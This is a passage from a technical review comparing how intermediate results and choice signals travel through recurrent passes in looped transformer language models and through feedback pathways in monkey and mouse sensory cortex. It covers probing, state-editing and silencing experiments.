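Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. In problems such as 2 * 3 + 1, the intermediate result 6 and the answer 7 both became more readable within the first few passes. There was little sign of step-by-step calculation, in which 6 would become readable before 7. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect the choice of decoder. In their models, linear probes usually found the intermediate nodes, but the logit lens followed every step in only one training run per design. Huginn was also trained differently from their models, so it may not work through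 such problems one step per pass.

### Rebuilding in Ouro and refreshing in Huginn

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared Huginn at 16 passes with Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes at one layer affect a later layer and averages this over many texts to produce a linear map from the earlier state to the later one. The lens also gives a direction in the state for each word, which they could use to replace or delete a concept.

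One prompt was a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Ouro's first pass, the lens showed only words for footwear. "Italy" appeared in the second pass and remained readable in the third and fourth. The linear map carried "Italy" from the middle layers to the last within a pass, but not from the middle layers of the second pass to those of the third, although the concept was readable in both.

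Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of every pass to predict the next token. In their account, each pass turns its conclusions into a prediction, and the next pass has to rebuild its internal concepts. But the failure of the linear map doesn't prove that pass 3 computes Italy a second time. The state entering pass 3 could still encode Italy in another form, which the layers of that pass then convert back.

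Edits give more direct evidence. The researchers used prompts whose answers depend on an unstated concept, replaced that concept with another, and counted how often the answer changed to match. They made 192 attempts for each set of passes:

| Passes edited in Ouro | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

When an edit in pass 2 failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place among the predicted tokens by the end of that pass. It then fell to 44th by the end of pass 4, while the original answer returned to first place, because later passes restored what the edit had removed. Failures in pass 4 must have another cause, since no pass follows it. In those failures, the original answer was already in first place and the edit was too weak to displace it. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show that later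 passes restored the original answer, and the researchers needed the rankings after each pass to tell the two causes apart.

When Wang and Reid removed only a concept's own direction from the pass 2 states, all 42 previously correct answers remained correct. When they removed the ten directions that best described each state, only 6 remained correct, whereas removing ten random directions left most answers unchanged. Ouro can evidently repair a small loss but not a large one, which may mean that later passes rely on conclusions from pass 2. However, Ouro doesn't feed the prompt back in, so later passes also get the prompt's words through these states, and the larger deletion may have damaged those too.

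When Huginn was given a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable in pass 2 or 3 and stayed readable through pass 16. Huginn may store the answer, or it may recompute it at every pass, because it receives the processed prompt again each time.

To test whether Huginn stores its answer or recomputes it from the prompt, Wang and Reid did not edit its state but replaced the processed prompt, from a chosen pass onwards, with that of a prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 tests, the final output changed to the new prompt's answer, even when the replacement began at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one ranked near the top within about four. A stored answer should have lasted longer, so they conclude that Huginn continually recomputes its content from the prompt and retains it for only about two passes.

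They also weakened the returning prompt, and at a quarter of its strength or less, none of eight prompts produced its original next token. This result alone would be poor evidence, because weakening a signal can push a network outside its normal range, as seems to have happened in Kular and colleagues' networks. The replacement avoids this problem because the incoming signal is still normal.

Edits to Huginn's state had an effect only near the end of its passes. Deleting ten directions over roughly the last two passes left none of 28 answers correct, but the same deletion a few passes earlier left 27 correct. Replacing a concept showed the same pattern, and editing the last stretch alone worked exactly as well as editing three stretches. These results are consistent with the prompt repairing earlier damage when it is fed back in. The Jacobian lens may also explain part of the effect, because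 each of its directions is reliable only within about two passes of the point where it was calculated.

So neither model just stores a finished conclusion and passes it along. We can't tell which design feature is responsible, because the comparison includes only one model of each kind, and the two differ in size, training and whether the prompt is fed back in.

### Late facts and inherited steps

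A variable may also appear in a late pass without depending on anything the earlier passes found. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented biographies, so that the models had to store each person's birth city, university, employer, major and birth date in their weights. For each pass, they then trained a separate linear decoder, whose output went into the model's own output step, and measured how much it reduced uncertainty about the facts.

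In models with eight passes, the decoders reached 95% of their final score after 3.9 passes when the training data covered 20,000 people, 5.5 passes for 50,000, and 6.7 for 100,000. The final scores were nearly the same, so larger sets of facts took more passes to become decodable but were about as easy to decode by the end.

The delay depended on the training. Massoli and colleagues trained matching models that had to predict the facts after every pass, with some separate output weights for each pass. In all eight configurations tested, the facts were almost as readable after the first pass as after the last, so the task did not require the several passes that the original models took. Finding a fact only from pass 5 onwards therefore doesn't show that it depends on a result from pass 4. Readability also doesn't show whether later passes keep the fact or retrieve it again.

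Replacing part of the state can distinguish these possibilities when a problem has several steps. Massoli and colleagues used a model from Kohli and colleagues that runs a four-layer block six times. Each question gives a starting item and a series of relations, like the chain of bosses, and the model must find the last item. Using probes, they found that the intermediate items became decodable in order, although neither the prompt nor the training target included them.

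On ten-step questions, the researchers identified the furthest item in the chain that the model had reliably reached by the start of a pass. They replaced the part of the state that encoded this item with the corresponding part from a donor question with a different starting item but the same remaining relations. The model should then give the donor's answer if it continued from the inherited item, or its original answer if it worked out the chain from the beginning in each pass.

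After the replacement, the model gave the donor's answer in 79% to 97% of cases, depending on the pass. A random change of the same size produced that answer in 10% to 21%. The replacement worked best at the start of pass 2, even though the model still had five of its six passes in which to undo it. In a control where the donor question reached the same item by a different route, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases, so the replacement itself did little damage. These results are good evidence that the model carries an intermediate item forward and computes the next one from it.

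The size of the replacement matters in this test because the model receives the prompt only once, and each later pass gets only the token states from the previous pass. Replacing every state would bring in the donor's entire question along with its intermediate item, so the model would give the donor's answer even if it recomputed everything. Massoli and colleagues changed only part of one token's state, which left the original starting item in place. Huginn receives the prompt again on every pass, so an experimenter can replace its state and its prompt separately.

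Sesodia and colleagues found something similar on the ring of nodes. They took states from a donor prompt with the same ring but a different starting node, and copied them in at the point where the model produces its answer. In two of three trained models, copying after pass 2 or later always produced the donor's answer, and in the third, copying did so after pass 6. These small models seem to carry over intermediate steps between passes more than Ouro carries over the concepts that Wang and Reid edited. One reason may be that Ouro was trained to make a prediction after every pass, but no experiment has changed only this and repeated the edits.

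### Sampled tokens as feedback

In an ordinary language model, each layer runs once per token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes text generation as a recurrence:

(memory after step t, output at step t) = f(memory after step t − 1, token at step t)

The memory is the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values that each layer computed for earlier tokens. The model uses the output to choose the next token, which then enters layer 1. As *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model normally computes new activity only for this token and reuses the stored keys and values for the earlier ones.

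Each layer reads only the keys and values cached for that same layer, and layer 1 computes its keys and values from the tokens themselves. The cache therefore cannot carry a result from layer 20 back to layer 1, which the result can reach only by influencing which token the model produces.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested whether the cache adds anything that the text doesn't determine. Six models each generated 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once by reprocessing the whole text at every step. The cache saved time, but each model produced the same tokens both times.

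Suppose a model reads a film review, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the review is positive, and then writes an explanation. Late layers may compute the verdict just before the answer. During the explanation, attention in layer 1 can copy information from the answer token, so a probe on layer 1 can predict the verdict. The probe's success doesn't show that layer 1 computed the verdict from the review.

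If a model gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability and draws one at random, repeated runs on the same review will have the same internal activity up to the answer, apart from small rounding differences. No probe on that activity could therefore predict the word better than chance. Layer 1 receives the word as its next input only after the model has drawn it.

An experimenter could test for feedback through a token by replacing "Yes" with "No" while keeping the review and the next few words the same. Those words should fit either verdict, as "because the film" does. A probe trained on normal runs would read the verdict from each layer at the word "film". At layer 1, it should find the replacement verdict. Deeper layers might also show the original verdict, since they can judge the review again or read a judgement that the same layers stored before the answer. These predictions are based on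 the architecture, since no published experiment seems to have made this comparison and probed the early layers.

After changing a word, the experimenter must recompute everything that follows it. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) found that models store conclusions about a piece of text at later tokens, such as punctuation and line breaks, so the old conclusion can remain if those tokens aren't updated. The experimenter should also probe the layers as well as watch the output because, as *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) explains, changing a token shows whether the model is sensitive to it, but not where or how the model uses it.

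The reverse comparison keeps the token the same and changes the internal states. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30. In one selected case, increasing the activity of a single late-layer neuron just before the answer changed the number from 17 to 15. The model produced "1" first in both runs, so the text was identical when it chose the second digit. Huang and Liu had also stopped the edit before the model processed the "1". They traced part of the difference to stored keys and values and to attention in an even later layer.

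At the digit "1", activity in the layers up to and including the edited one must have been the same in both runs, because those layers received the same tokens and the same stored values. A probe on those layers could not have told whether the next digit would be 7 or 5. The edit could affect only the layers above until the model produced its second digit. Layer 1 would then receive a 7 or a 5.

Model states can differ even when the tokens below them are identical. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) placed rows of dots between a question and its answer and found that models encode intermediate results at the dots. In one task, replacing the stored keys and values at the dots with those from another problem changed the answer in about 35% of cases, although the dots were the same.

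## Choice signals in the visual cortex of monkeys

In an artificial network, a researcher can cut a connection, or replace what it carries, and run the same input again. Researchers who record from monkeys have rarely been able to do either, so they have mostly had to infer from the recordings whether a signal came up from the eyes or down from the decision. They have argued longest about a small effect in the visual cortex. Many neurons there fire slightly more when the monkey is about to choose the answer that matches their preferred stimulus, even when the picture stays the same. In the 1990s researchers took this as a sign that the neurons help to make the decision, but later work suggests that a good part of the effect comes from feedback.

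### Choice probability

Choice probability measures this effect in a single neuron. Suppose a neuron prefers rightward motion, and a monkey sees the same ambiguous stimulus six times. The neuron fires 9, 12 and 15 spikes on the three trials where the monkey chooses "right", and 8, 10 and 11 spikes on the three where it chooses "left". There are nine ways to pair a "right" trial with a "left" trial. The "right" trial has more spikes in seven of them, because 12 and 15 exceed all three "left" counts and 9 exceeds only the 8. The choice probability is this fraction, 7/9, or about 0.78.

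A choice probability of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that the neuron fires less before choices of its preferred direction. The stimulus has to stay the same across the trials being compared. Rightward motion makes a neuron that prefers it fire more and also makes the monkey more likely to choose "right", so if the stimulus varied, firing and choice would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

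### The feedforward reading

*A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996) reported choice probabilities for 299 neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), where most neurons respond to the direction of motion. Four monkeys watched moving dots for two seconds and then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. The dots appeared in the receptive field of the recorded neuron and moved in its preferred direction or the opposite one. Choice probability averaged about 0.55, and neurons fired about 7% more before choices of their preferred direction. Only about a quarter of the neurons had choice probabilities that differed significantly from 0.5, but 84% of those were above 0.5.

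The dots were partly random, so some trials may have contained a little more rightward motion by chance, affecting both the neuron's firing and the monkey's choice. Britten and colleagues checked this by showing exactly the same dots on every trial, and choice probability hardly changed.

They concluded that noise in MT neurons influences the decision. Their evidence for this direction of influence came mostly from timing. In 75 neurons with clear choice signals, the difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and stayed level for the rest of the stimulus. They expected feedback from a decision to appear later and grow as the monkey decided. They also found no difference before the dots appeared, which they took as evidence against an earlier bias or a shift of attention.

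Other results fitted the same account. When the researchers moved the dots outside the receptive fields of 33 neurons, choice probability fell to slightly below 0.5, as expected if those neurons no longer carried useful information. Neurons more sensitive to motion also tended to have higher choice probabilities, though this was clear in only two of the four monkeys.

Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996), in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, used a model that pools the responses of many MT neurons to study how one neuron out of many thousands could predict a choice. Parker explains that this is possible because the neurons share noise. The responses of pairs of MT neurons have correlations of about 0.15 to 0.18, so one neuron partly reflects the noise of the whole pool. With correlations of this size, a pool of 50 to 100 neurons can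 account for the decision. But the model needed unrealistic values for its other settings to produce choice probabilities as high as 0.67, which some later studies found.

### A mismatch over time

Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, tested the feedforward account by measuring which parts of the stimulus the monkeys used. Two monkeys judged whether a patch of dots lay in front of or behind its surroundings. The depth of the dots changed at random 96 times a second during each two-second trial. The researchers recorded 76 neurons in V2, the area next to V1, and analysed 17,200 trials in which they had added no signal favouring either answer.

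For each moment of the trial, they compared the depths that came before "near" choices with those that came before "far" choices. A large difference means that the stimulus at that moment influenced the choice. This influence fell substantially over the two seconds, so the monkeys relied mostly on the start of the stimulus. In the 57 neurons with choice probabilities above 0.5, choice probability levelled off after about half a second and did not fall afterwards, even though the stimulus's influence did.

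The mismatch is a problem for the feedforward account, in which a neuron's noise reaches the decision by the same path as its response to the stimulus. If the late part of the stimulus has less influence on the decision, late noise should also have less influence, and choice probability should fall.

The effect of reward size was a second contradiction. After three correct answers in a row, the monkeys earned about three times as much for the next one. They used the stimulus more when the larger reward was available, so noise in the neurons that encoded it should have influenced their choices more. Yet choice probability was lower on those trials. Nienborg and Cumming suggest that the monkeys often began a trial leaning towards one answer, and that this bias also changed the firing of V2 neurons. With a small reward, the monkeys attended less to the stimulus, so the bias determined more of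 their choices and the neurons' firing predicted those choices better.

For each depth, they also compared a neuron's responses before one choice with its responses before the other. The responses were larger before the choice that matched the neuron's preference, by a constant factor that averaged 1.16, which was more than noise alone could explain. Attention multiplies the responses of sensory neurons in a similar way.

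This weakens Britten and colleagues' argument from activity before the stimulus. A bias that multiplies firing by 1.16 adds 8 spikes per second to a response of 50, but less than one to a resting rate of 4. It could go unnoticed until the dots appear, then show up as soon as the neuron responds. So a choice signal that starts early and stays level could also come from a bias, even if it appears too soon to be feedback from a finished decision.

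Nienborg and Cumming accept that the V2 neurons might have been innocent bystanders, and that a sufficiently complex version of this explanation might fit all their data. They prefer feedback because it explains the timing, the reward effect and the multiplication together. Their results don't settle what the feedback carries. The reward effect suggests that it carries a bias that exists before the stimulus, but it may also carry the decision as it forms.

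### Models that allow both routes

Sensory noise and feedback can each supply part of the signal at different times. A small calculation shows how they could add up to a level time course. Suppose the stimulus favours neither answer and the choice depends on the sign of

decision variable = 3E + L

where E is the pooled noise of the relevant sensory neurons in the first half of the trial and L is their pooled noise in the second half. E and L are independent and have variance 1. Take one neuron whose activity also has variance 1 and has a correlation of 0.2 with the pool in the same half. Its correlation with the decision variable is 0.2 × 3/√10 = 0.19 in the first half and 0.2 × 1/√10 = 0.06 in the second. By the approximation used earlier for the mixed network, its choice probability is 0.585 in the first half and 0.528 in the second.

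Now suppose the decision area sends back some of the evidence it has collected, adding 0.135E to the neuron's activity in the second half. Choice probability in that half rises to 0.585, the same as in the first. A researcher would see a steady choice signal, even though its main source had changed from noise to feedback.

*Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities* (Wimmer, Compte and colleagues, 2015) reports this pattern in a more realistic model, in which a sensory circuit and an evidence-collecting circuit connect in both directions. The second circuit takes in evidence for only part of the trial, which matches how monkeys behave when the stimulus lasts a fixed time. Sensory noise therefore contributes less to choice probability as the trial goes on, while feedback from the second circuit grows, and together they sustain choice probability.

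The table shows what each source should produce on its own, and what sensory noise and feedback of the decision should produce together.

| Source of the choice signal | Expected time course of choice probability |
|---|---|
| Sensory noise, if the whole stimulus counts equally | Appears with the response and stays level |
| Sensory noise, if the early stimulus counts most | Appears with the response, then falls |
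| Feedback of the decision as it forms | Near 0.5 at first, then rises |
| A bias from before the stimulus that multiplies responses | Appears with the response and stays level |
| Sensory noise early and feedback of the decision later | Appears with the response and can stay level |

The time course that Britten and colleagues observed fits three rows of the table, so it can't establish the feedforward account without a separate measurement of how the monkeys weighted the stimulus. The table also omits some possibilities that Macke and Nienborg list in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, including connections among the sensory neurons and a common input, which researchers may be unable to observe, that affects both the neuron and the choice.

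### Neurons that could not have informed the decision

Another way to isolate feedback is to look for choice signals in neurons that the monkey has no reason to use. In *Decision-related feedback in visual cortex lacks spatial selectivity*, Quinn, Seillier and colleagues (2021) gave two monkeys the same kind of depth task with two patches of dots, one on each side of the screen. In each block of trials, a cue indicated which patch to judge. The other patch varied independently, so it gave no information about the right answer.

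The monkeys ignored the irrelevant patch almost completely. Random changes in its depth had no consistent effect on their choices. Noise in the neurons that responded to the patch should therefore have had little effect on the monkeys' choices either. Under a purely feedforward account, those neurons should have had choice probabilities close to 0.5.

Instead, their choice signal was nearly as strong as that of the relevant neurons. The researchers recorded 703 units in V2 and 486 in V3 and V3A, two areas further along the visual pathway. The table gives average choice probabilities.

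| Area | Relevant patch in the receptive field | Irrelevant patch in the receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| V3 and V3A | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Units with a strong choice signal for the relevant patch also tended to have one for the irrelevant patch (r = 0.61 in V2). The effect was much weaker in one monkey, where the signal for the irrelevant patch was only just significant in V2 and not significant in V3 or V3A.

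Quinn and colleagues inferred feedback by ruling out other explanations, without blocking it directly. The monkeys reported their answers with eye movements in varying directions, so a signal related to the eye movement couldn't be mistaken for a choice signal. When the monkeys simply looked at a fixed point, a patch on one side had no measurable effect on neurons that responded to the other side.

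The most serious alternative to feedback was shared noise. If neurons on both sides of the brain varied together according to their preferred depth, those responding to the irrelevant patch could predict the choice just because their activity varied with that of the neurons the monkey used. Quinn and colleagues found no such pattern across the two sides while the monkeys were not doing the task. Feedback is therefore the most likely explanation, though it may carry a bias towards "near" or "far" rather than the decision. They connect the signal with feature-based attention, which strengthens responses to an attended feature, such as a particular depth, throughout the visual field.

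These results seem to conflict with those of Britten and colleagues, who found that neurons lost their choice signal when the dots were outside their receptive fields. But in the newer experiment, every neuron had a patch to respond to. Feedback that multiplies a neuron's response would have had much less to multiply in the older experiment. This may not be the whole explanation, because Britten and colleagues found that choice probability depended on firing rate only in neurons that were almost silent.

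The relevant neurons may still have influenced the decision. Quinn and colleagues measured the choice signal as a correlation, which averaged 0.11 in V2 for neurons that respond to the relevant patch and 0.07 for those that respond to the irrelevant one. If feedback affects both groups equally, the difference of 0.04, a little over a third of the signal, would be the feedforward share. But this difference emerged late in the trial, whereas the monkeys relied mostly on what the relevant patch showed early in the trial. The difference may therefore partly reflect weaker feedback to the irrelevant group, in which case the feedforward share is smaller.

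### Choice signals that differ from stimulus signals

Recording several neurons at once provides another clue. If two neurons both fire one extra spike when the dots move right, and their noise is independent and equally large, then the sum of their spike counts helps determine the direction but the difference does not. A decision that made the best use of the pair would depend only on the sum. If the difference also predicts the choice, then either the decision uses the neurons poorly and lets in irrelevant noise, or the choice signal reached them by another route.

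In *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*, Zhao, Yates and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to recordings from three monkeys that watched seven 150-millisecond pulses of motion and reported the overall direction. The researchers reduced the activity of each group of MT neurons to four shared patterns, one of which carried most of the information about the motion. On trials with weak motion, after subtracting the effect of the stimulus, choice probability was 0.546 for this pattern and 0.591 for the other three combined. Most of the choice signal therefore lay outside the pattern that represented the stimulus.

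To decide between a poor readout and feedback, Zhao and colleagues examined when the choice signal appeared. They trained linear probes on the three patterns unrelated to the stimulus. Probes trained on the middle and late parts of the trial decoded a choice signal that grew slowly and peaked around the end of the motion. Motion strongly influenced the choice soon after it appeared, so they expected a signal caused by the readout to appear earlier. They concluded that the late signal is probably feedback. A probe trained on the early part of the trial decoded a signal that stayed constant throughout, which they suggest could be a bias.

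This kind of feedback would leave the information about motion intact, much as the third unit of the copying network holds y without disturbing a and b. But the timing is only indirect evidence, because lateral connections within MT could also produce a slow rise. We would expect the smaller choice signal in the stimulus pattern if noise in MT also affects the decision, although feedback could produce it too.

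Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, extended the timing argument by changing which part of the trial the monkeys relied on, instead of only measuring it. MT responses changed strongly with the monkeys' strategy. Some parts of those responses could not be explained by downstream areas reading motion from MT.

The usual way of calculating choice probability can also hide feedback. A neuron's preferred stimulus determines which choice counts as preferred, and researchers often estimate that preference while the monkey does the task. Feedback of the choice could then create an apparent preference for the matching stimulus, as it did for the motion units in Wu and Zhou's networks. The neuron's choice probability would be above 0.5, as the feedforward account predicts, even if the neuron had contributed nothing to the choice.

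*Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki, 2017) reports neurons of this kind in monkeys that judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Regression separated the effects of the stimulus and the choice on each neuron. Choice had the larger effect in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), and the stimulus did in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), which also responds to visual motion. In both areas, a neuron's preferred direction usually didn't predict its preferred choice. Some neurons that responded more to leftward movement fired more before "right" choices. A simple feedforward account doesn't predict this mismatch, which ordinary choice probabilities often concealed.

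### Different time courses in V1 and V2

*Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (Ziemba, Goris and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to both accounts. Two monkeys saw a patch of texture for half a second and judged whether it looked more like a natural texture or like noise with the same basic spatial frequencies. The researchers recorded one neuron at a time in V1 or V2 and calculated choice probability for textures halfway between the two.

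In one monkey, choice probability in V1 stayed near 0.5 for the first 300 milliseconds of the response, then rose until just before the texture disappeared. In V2 of the same monkey, it exceeded 0.5 soon after the response began, peaked at about 150 milliseconds and then remained roughly constant. Ziemba and colleagues think the late signal in V1 is probably feedback. They note that the early signal in V2 lacks the delay expected of feedback, and that even in models with strong feedback, such an early onset comes from sensory noise.

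The V2 result is some of the better evidence for a feedforward contribution, but a bias that multiplies responses could also appear early. The V1 result has another possible explanation. In this monkey, V1 neurons took more than 400 milliseconds to become most sensitive to the difference between textures. If V1 developed useful information about the texture only late in the trial, noise in that information could have begun to predict the choice late as well.

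The second monkey performed the task about as well, but its choice probability stayed around 0.5 in both areas throughout the trial. When the same animals had earlier judged the orientation of a grating, the first monkey's choice signals were reversed, and its neurons fired less before choices that matched their preference. Noise that pushed the decision towards a neuron's preferred answer would not cause this reversal. Ziemba and colleagues conclude that choice signals in early visual areas do not reliably indicate that those areas take part in the decision.

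### Silencing the feedback

None of these experiments silenced a feedback pathway, and no published study in monkeys appears to have silenced one and then measured choice probability in the area that lost its feedback. The evidence for feedback therefore comes from the timing and structure of the choice signals, and from neurons that the monkeys had no reason to use.

An experiment that silenced feedback but measured only attention or visual responses would not fill this gap, because feedback can evidently affect a visual area without producing a choice signal there. In Quinn and colleagues' V2 recordings, the strength of a neuron's choice signal was unrelated to how much spatial attention changed its firing. In Ziemba and colleagues' second monkey, neurons in V1 and V2 began firing more shortly before the texture appeared. Nothing on the screen could have caused this increase, so it must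 have come from within the brain, but the same neurons had no consistent choice signal.

Researchers have silenced whole areas to test whether monkeys need them to make a choice. Zaidel and colleagues report that silencing MSTd made monkeys worse at judging their direction of movement but silencing VIP did not, even though choice probabilities are higher in VIP. This is good evidence that an area can have a strong choice signal without being necessary for the choice, but it doesn't show where the signal in VIP came from.

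Silencing the area that makes the decision would also be a poor test of feedback to the visual cortex. If the monkey then had to guess, noise in its sensory neurons would no longer influence its answer, so choice probability would fall to 0.5 under the feedforward account as well. The experimenter would need to silence only the feedback connections to the visual cortex and check that the monkey still used the stimulus as before. In Quinn and colleagues' experiment with two patches, if the choice signal in neurons responding to the irrelevant patch comes from feedback, it should disappear. Any signal that remained in neurons responding to the relevant patch might be the feedforward share.

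## Choice signals in the sensory cortex of mice

Mice allow experiments that are difficult in monkeys. Researchers can use genetic tools to make chosen neurons glow when active, or to switch neurons off with light (optogenetics). They can also record from axons, the long fibres that connect brain areas, to find out what signals a feedback connection carries.

Much of this work concerns the whiskers. Signals from touch receptors at the base of a whisker pass through the brainstem and thalamus to the primary somatosensory cortex (S1), the touch equivalent of V1. S1 and a secondary area downstream of it, S2, project to each other.

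### From the whisker to the cortex

Yang, Kwon and colleagues (2016), in *Origins of choice-related activity in mouse somatosensory cortex*, looked for the first stage of this pathway where activity predicts a mouse's choice. On each trial a tone warned the mouse, and a second later a device either vibrated one whisker for half a second or did nothing. Licking after a vibration earned a drop of water. The mice were right about 70% of the time and missed many vibrations, so the researchers could compare trials where a mouse detected the vibration (hits) with trials where it didn't (misses).

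The table shows how activity differed between hits and misses before the mice typically reacted. Detect probability is choice probability calculated for a detection task, so 0.5 is chance.

| Stage | Recorded | Hits | Misses | Detect probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch receptors | 17 neurons | 82.5 spikes per second | 79.2 | 0.52 (not significant) |
| Thalamus, 5–14 ms after onset | 17 small groups of neurons | 162.7 spikes per second | 125.2 | 0.60 |
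| Thalamus, next 100 ms | The same groups | 51.4 spikes per second | 50.1 | 0.51 (not significant) |
| S1, voltage inside the neuron | 22 neurons | Rise of 5.7 millivolts | 4.3 | 0.58 |
| Axons from S2 to S1 | 167 axons | Brightness up 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.53 |

The receptor neurons signalled the vibration very reliably but responded about equally on hits and misses, so a weaker signal from the whisker probably did not cause the misses. In the thalamus, responses on hits and misses differed for only about 10 milliseconds. In S1, the difference appeared within about 30 milliseconds and lasted for the rest of the trial.

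The brief difference in the thalamus might still have started the lasting one in S1. To test this, Yang and colleagues used light to add a short burst of spikes to the thalamus just after the whisker began to move. The stronger of two light levels raised the thalamic peak by 45%, more than the natural 30% difference between hits and misses. Firing in S1 rose for only about 30 milliseconds, and the mice did not detect more vibrations. The thalamic burst is therefore unlikely to explain the lasting signal by itself, though S1's own circuits might prolong such a burst on only some trials.

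The recordings from axons provide more direct evidence of feedback than the monkey studies did, because they show a choice signal travelling along a feedback connection. But they don't measure how much of the signal in S1 arrives that way, and Yang and colleagues list other possible sources, including motor areas and a different part of the thalamus.

Their recordings also suggest an explanation for a finding in monkeys, that neurons more sensitive to a stimulus tend to have higher choice probabilities. In the mice, nearly all the S1 neurons had a larger rise in voltage on hits, but only some fired extra spikes as a result. This depended on the neuron's reversal potential, the voltage towards which the whisker's input pushes it. If the reversal potential is above the neuron's firing threshold, the input can make the neuron fire. The gap between the two voltages accounted for about 60% of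 the variation between neurons in detect probability, and about the same share of the variation in sensitivity to the vibration. Sensitive neurons could therefore have high choice probabilities even if the extra voltage came entirely from feedback.

### A loop between S1 and S2

In *Sensory and decision-related activity propagate in a cortical feedback loop during touch* (2016), Kwon, Yang and colleagues compared S1 with S2 using nearly the same task. They imaged 1,370 neurons in S1 and 607 in S2 that responded during the task. For each moment of the trial, they trained decoders on all the responsive neurons they had recorded simultaneously, using random forests, which combine many decision trees and can find nonlinear patterns. Decoders trained on S1 were better at identifying whether the whisker had moved, while those trained on S2 were slightly better at identifying the mouse's choice.

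In four other mice, the researchers imaged both areas at once. They could decode choice better from the two areas together than from either alone, and inferred that the areas encode it in partly different ways. But two noisy copies of the same signal would also give this result. Suppose each area's recording contains the choice, +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe would then decode the choice correctly 84% of the time from either recording and 92% of the time from their average, even if S1 only copied the choice from S2.

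Other evidence suggests that S1 does more than receive a copy of the choice signal. Kwon and colleagues used a dye to identify the S1 neurons that send axons to S2, and these had higher detect probabilities than their unlabelled neighbours. The researchers then imaged axons running in each direction between the two areas. The vibration was easier to decode from the S1-to-S2 axons, while the choice was about equally decodable from both sets. Four of the ten sessions with S2-to-S1 axons came from earlier published experiments, so the axon results are not an entirely new confirmation.

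Activity related to the choice thus travels in both directions, and Kwon and colleagues propose that feedback reinforces a computation that begins in the feedforward pathway. This resembles the mixed network worked through by hand, in which upstream noise helps cause a choice and feedback then makes the choice easier to decode upstream. Their imaging was too slow to show which area's choice signal came first.

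Faster recordings suggest that an early choice signal in S1 is poor evidence against feedback. In *A Non-canonical Feedback Circuit for Rapid Interactions between Somatosensory Cortices*, Minamisawa, Kwon and colleagues (2018) measured how soon neurons responded to a moving whisker. Firing rose after 6.1 milliseconds in S1, 7.6 in S2, and 10.3 in a group of S2 neurons that send axons back to S1. These times are for the response to touch rather than the choice, but they show that feedback can reach S1 almost as soon as S1 itself responds.

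### Silencing an area and silencing a pathway

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether mice need S2 for the task. They silenced patches of cortex by activating inhibitory neurons with light. They aimed the light at S2, at the part of S1 that represents the vibrating whisker, or at a control site about a millimetre away, in a part of S1 that represents other whiskers. In separate recordings, they measured how strongly neurons in the relevant part of S1 still responded to the whisker.

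| Where the light fell | Response remaining in S1 | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | 61% | Large |
| Control site | 46% | Much smaller |
| S1, at the recording site | 29% | About as large as for S2 |

Light on the control site reduced S1's response at least as much as light on S2 did, but it impaired performance far less. So the impairment from silencing S2 can't be due only to the reduced response in S1, which is good evidence that the mice used S2.

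This experiment could not measure feedback, because light on the control site caused a larger drop than light on S2. Some of the suppression probably spreads sideways through the cortex. Babl and colleagues (2019) found that exciting inhibitory neurons with light silences tissue well beyond the target, even when the light is dim. The drop to 61% under S2 illumination could come from this spread, from lost feedback, or from both.

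Light confined perfectly to S2 would still silence its own processing and its output to the rest of the brain, along with its feedback to S1. To weaken only the feedback, a researcher can make S2 neurons produce a protein that suppresses them in response to light, then shine light on the ends of their axons in S1. S2 can then keep working while its signals to S1 weaken.

The two methods can give different results in the same animals. *Posteromedial thalamic nucleus activity significantly contributes to perceptual discrimination* compares them in POm, a part of the thalamus linked to both S1 and S2. When the researchers suppressed POm itself with a drug, four mice went from 84% correct to 74%. When they used light to suppress only the axons that reach POm from the motor cortex, performance stayed at 88%. They conclude that these axons don't carry the perceptual information that POm needs.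 But they tested only four mice, and the light may not have blocked every axon, so they could have missed a small contribution.

Researchers have also silenced feedback axons in S1 that come from a motor area called M2, rather than from S2. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of optogenetic studies, describes an experiment in which they recorded from S1 while touching a mouse's hind paw. Silencing the M2 axons left the first, fast response in S1 unchanged but made a slower second wave much smaller. Silencing the same axons in freely moving mice made them worse at telling textures or other tactile stimuli apart. The late part of S1's activity therefore depended on feedback, and the mice seem to have used it. This is close to the experiment needed to test whether the choice signal depends on feedback, although the late wave is a response to touch and may contain no information about a choice.

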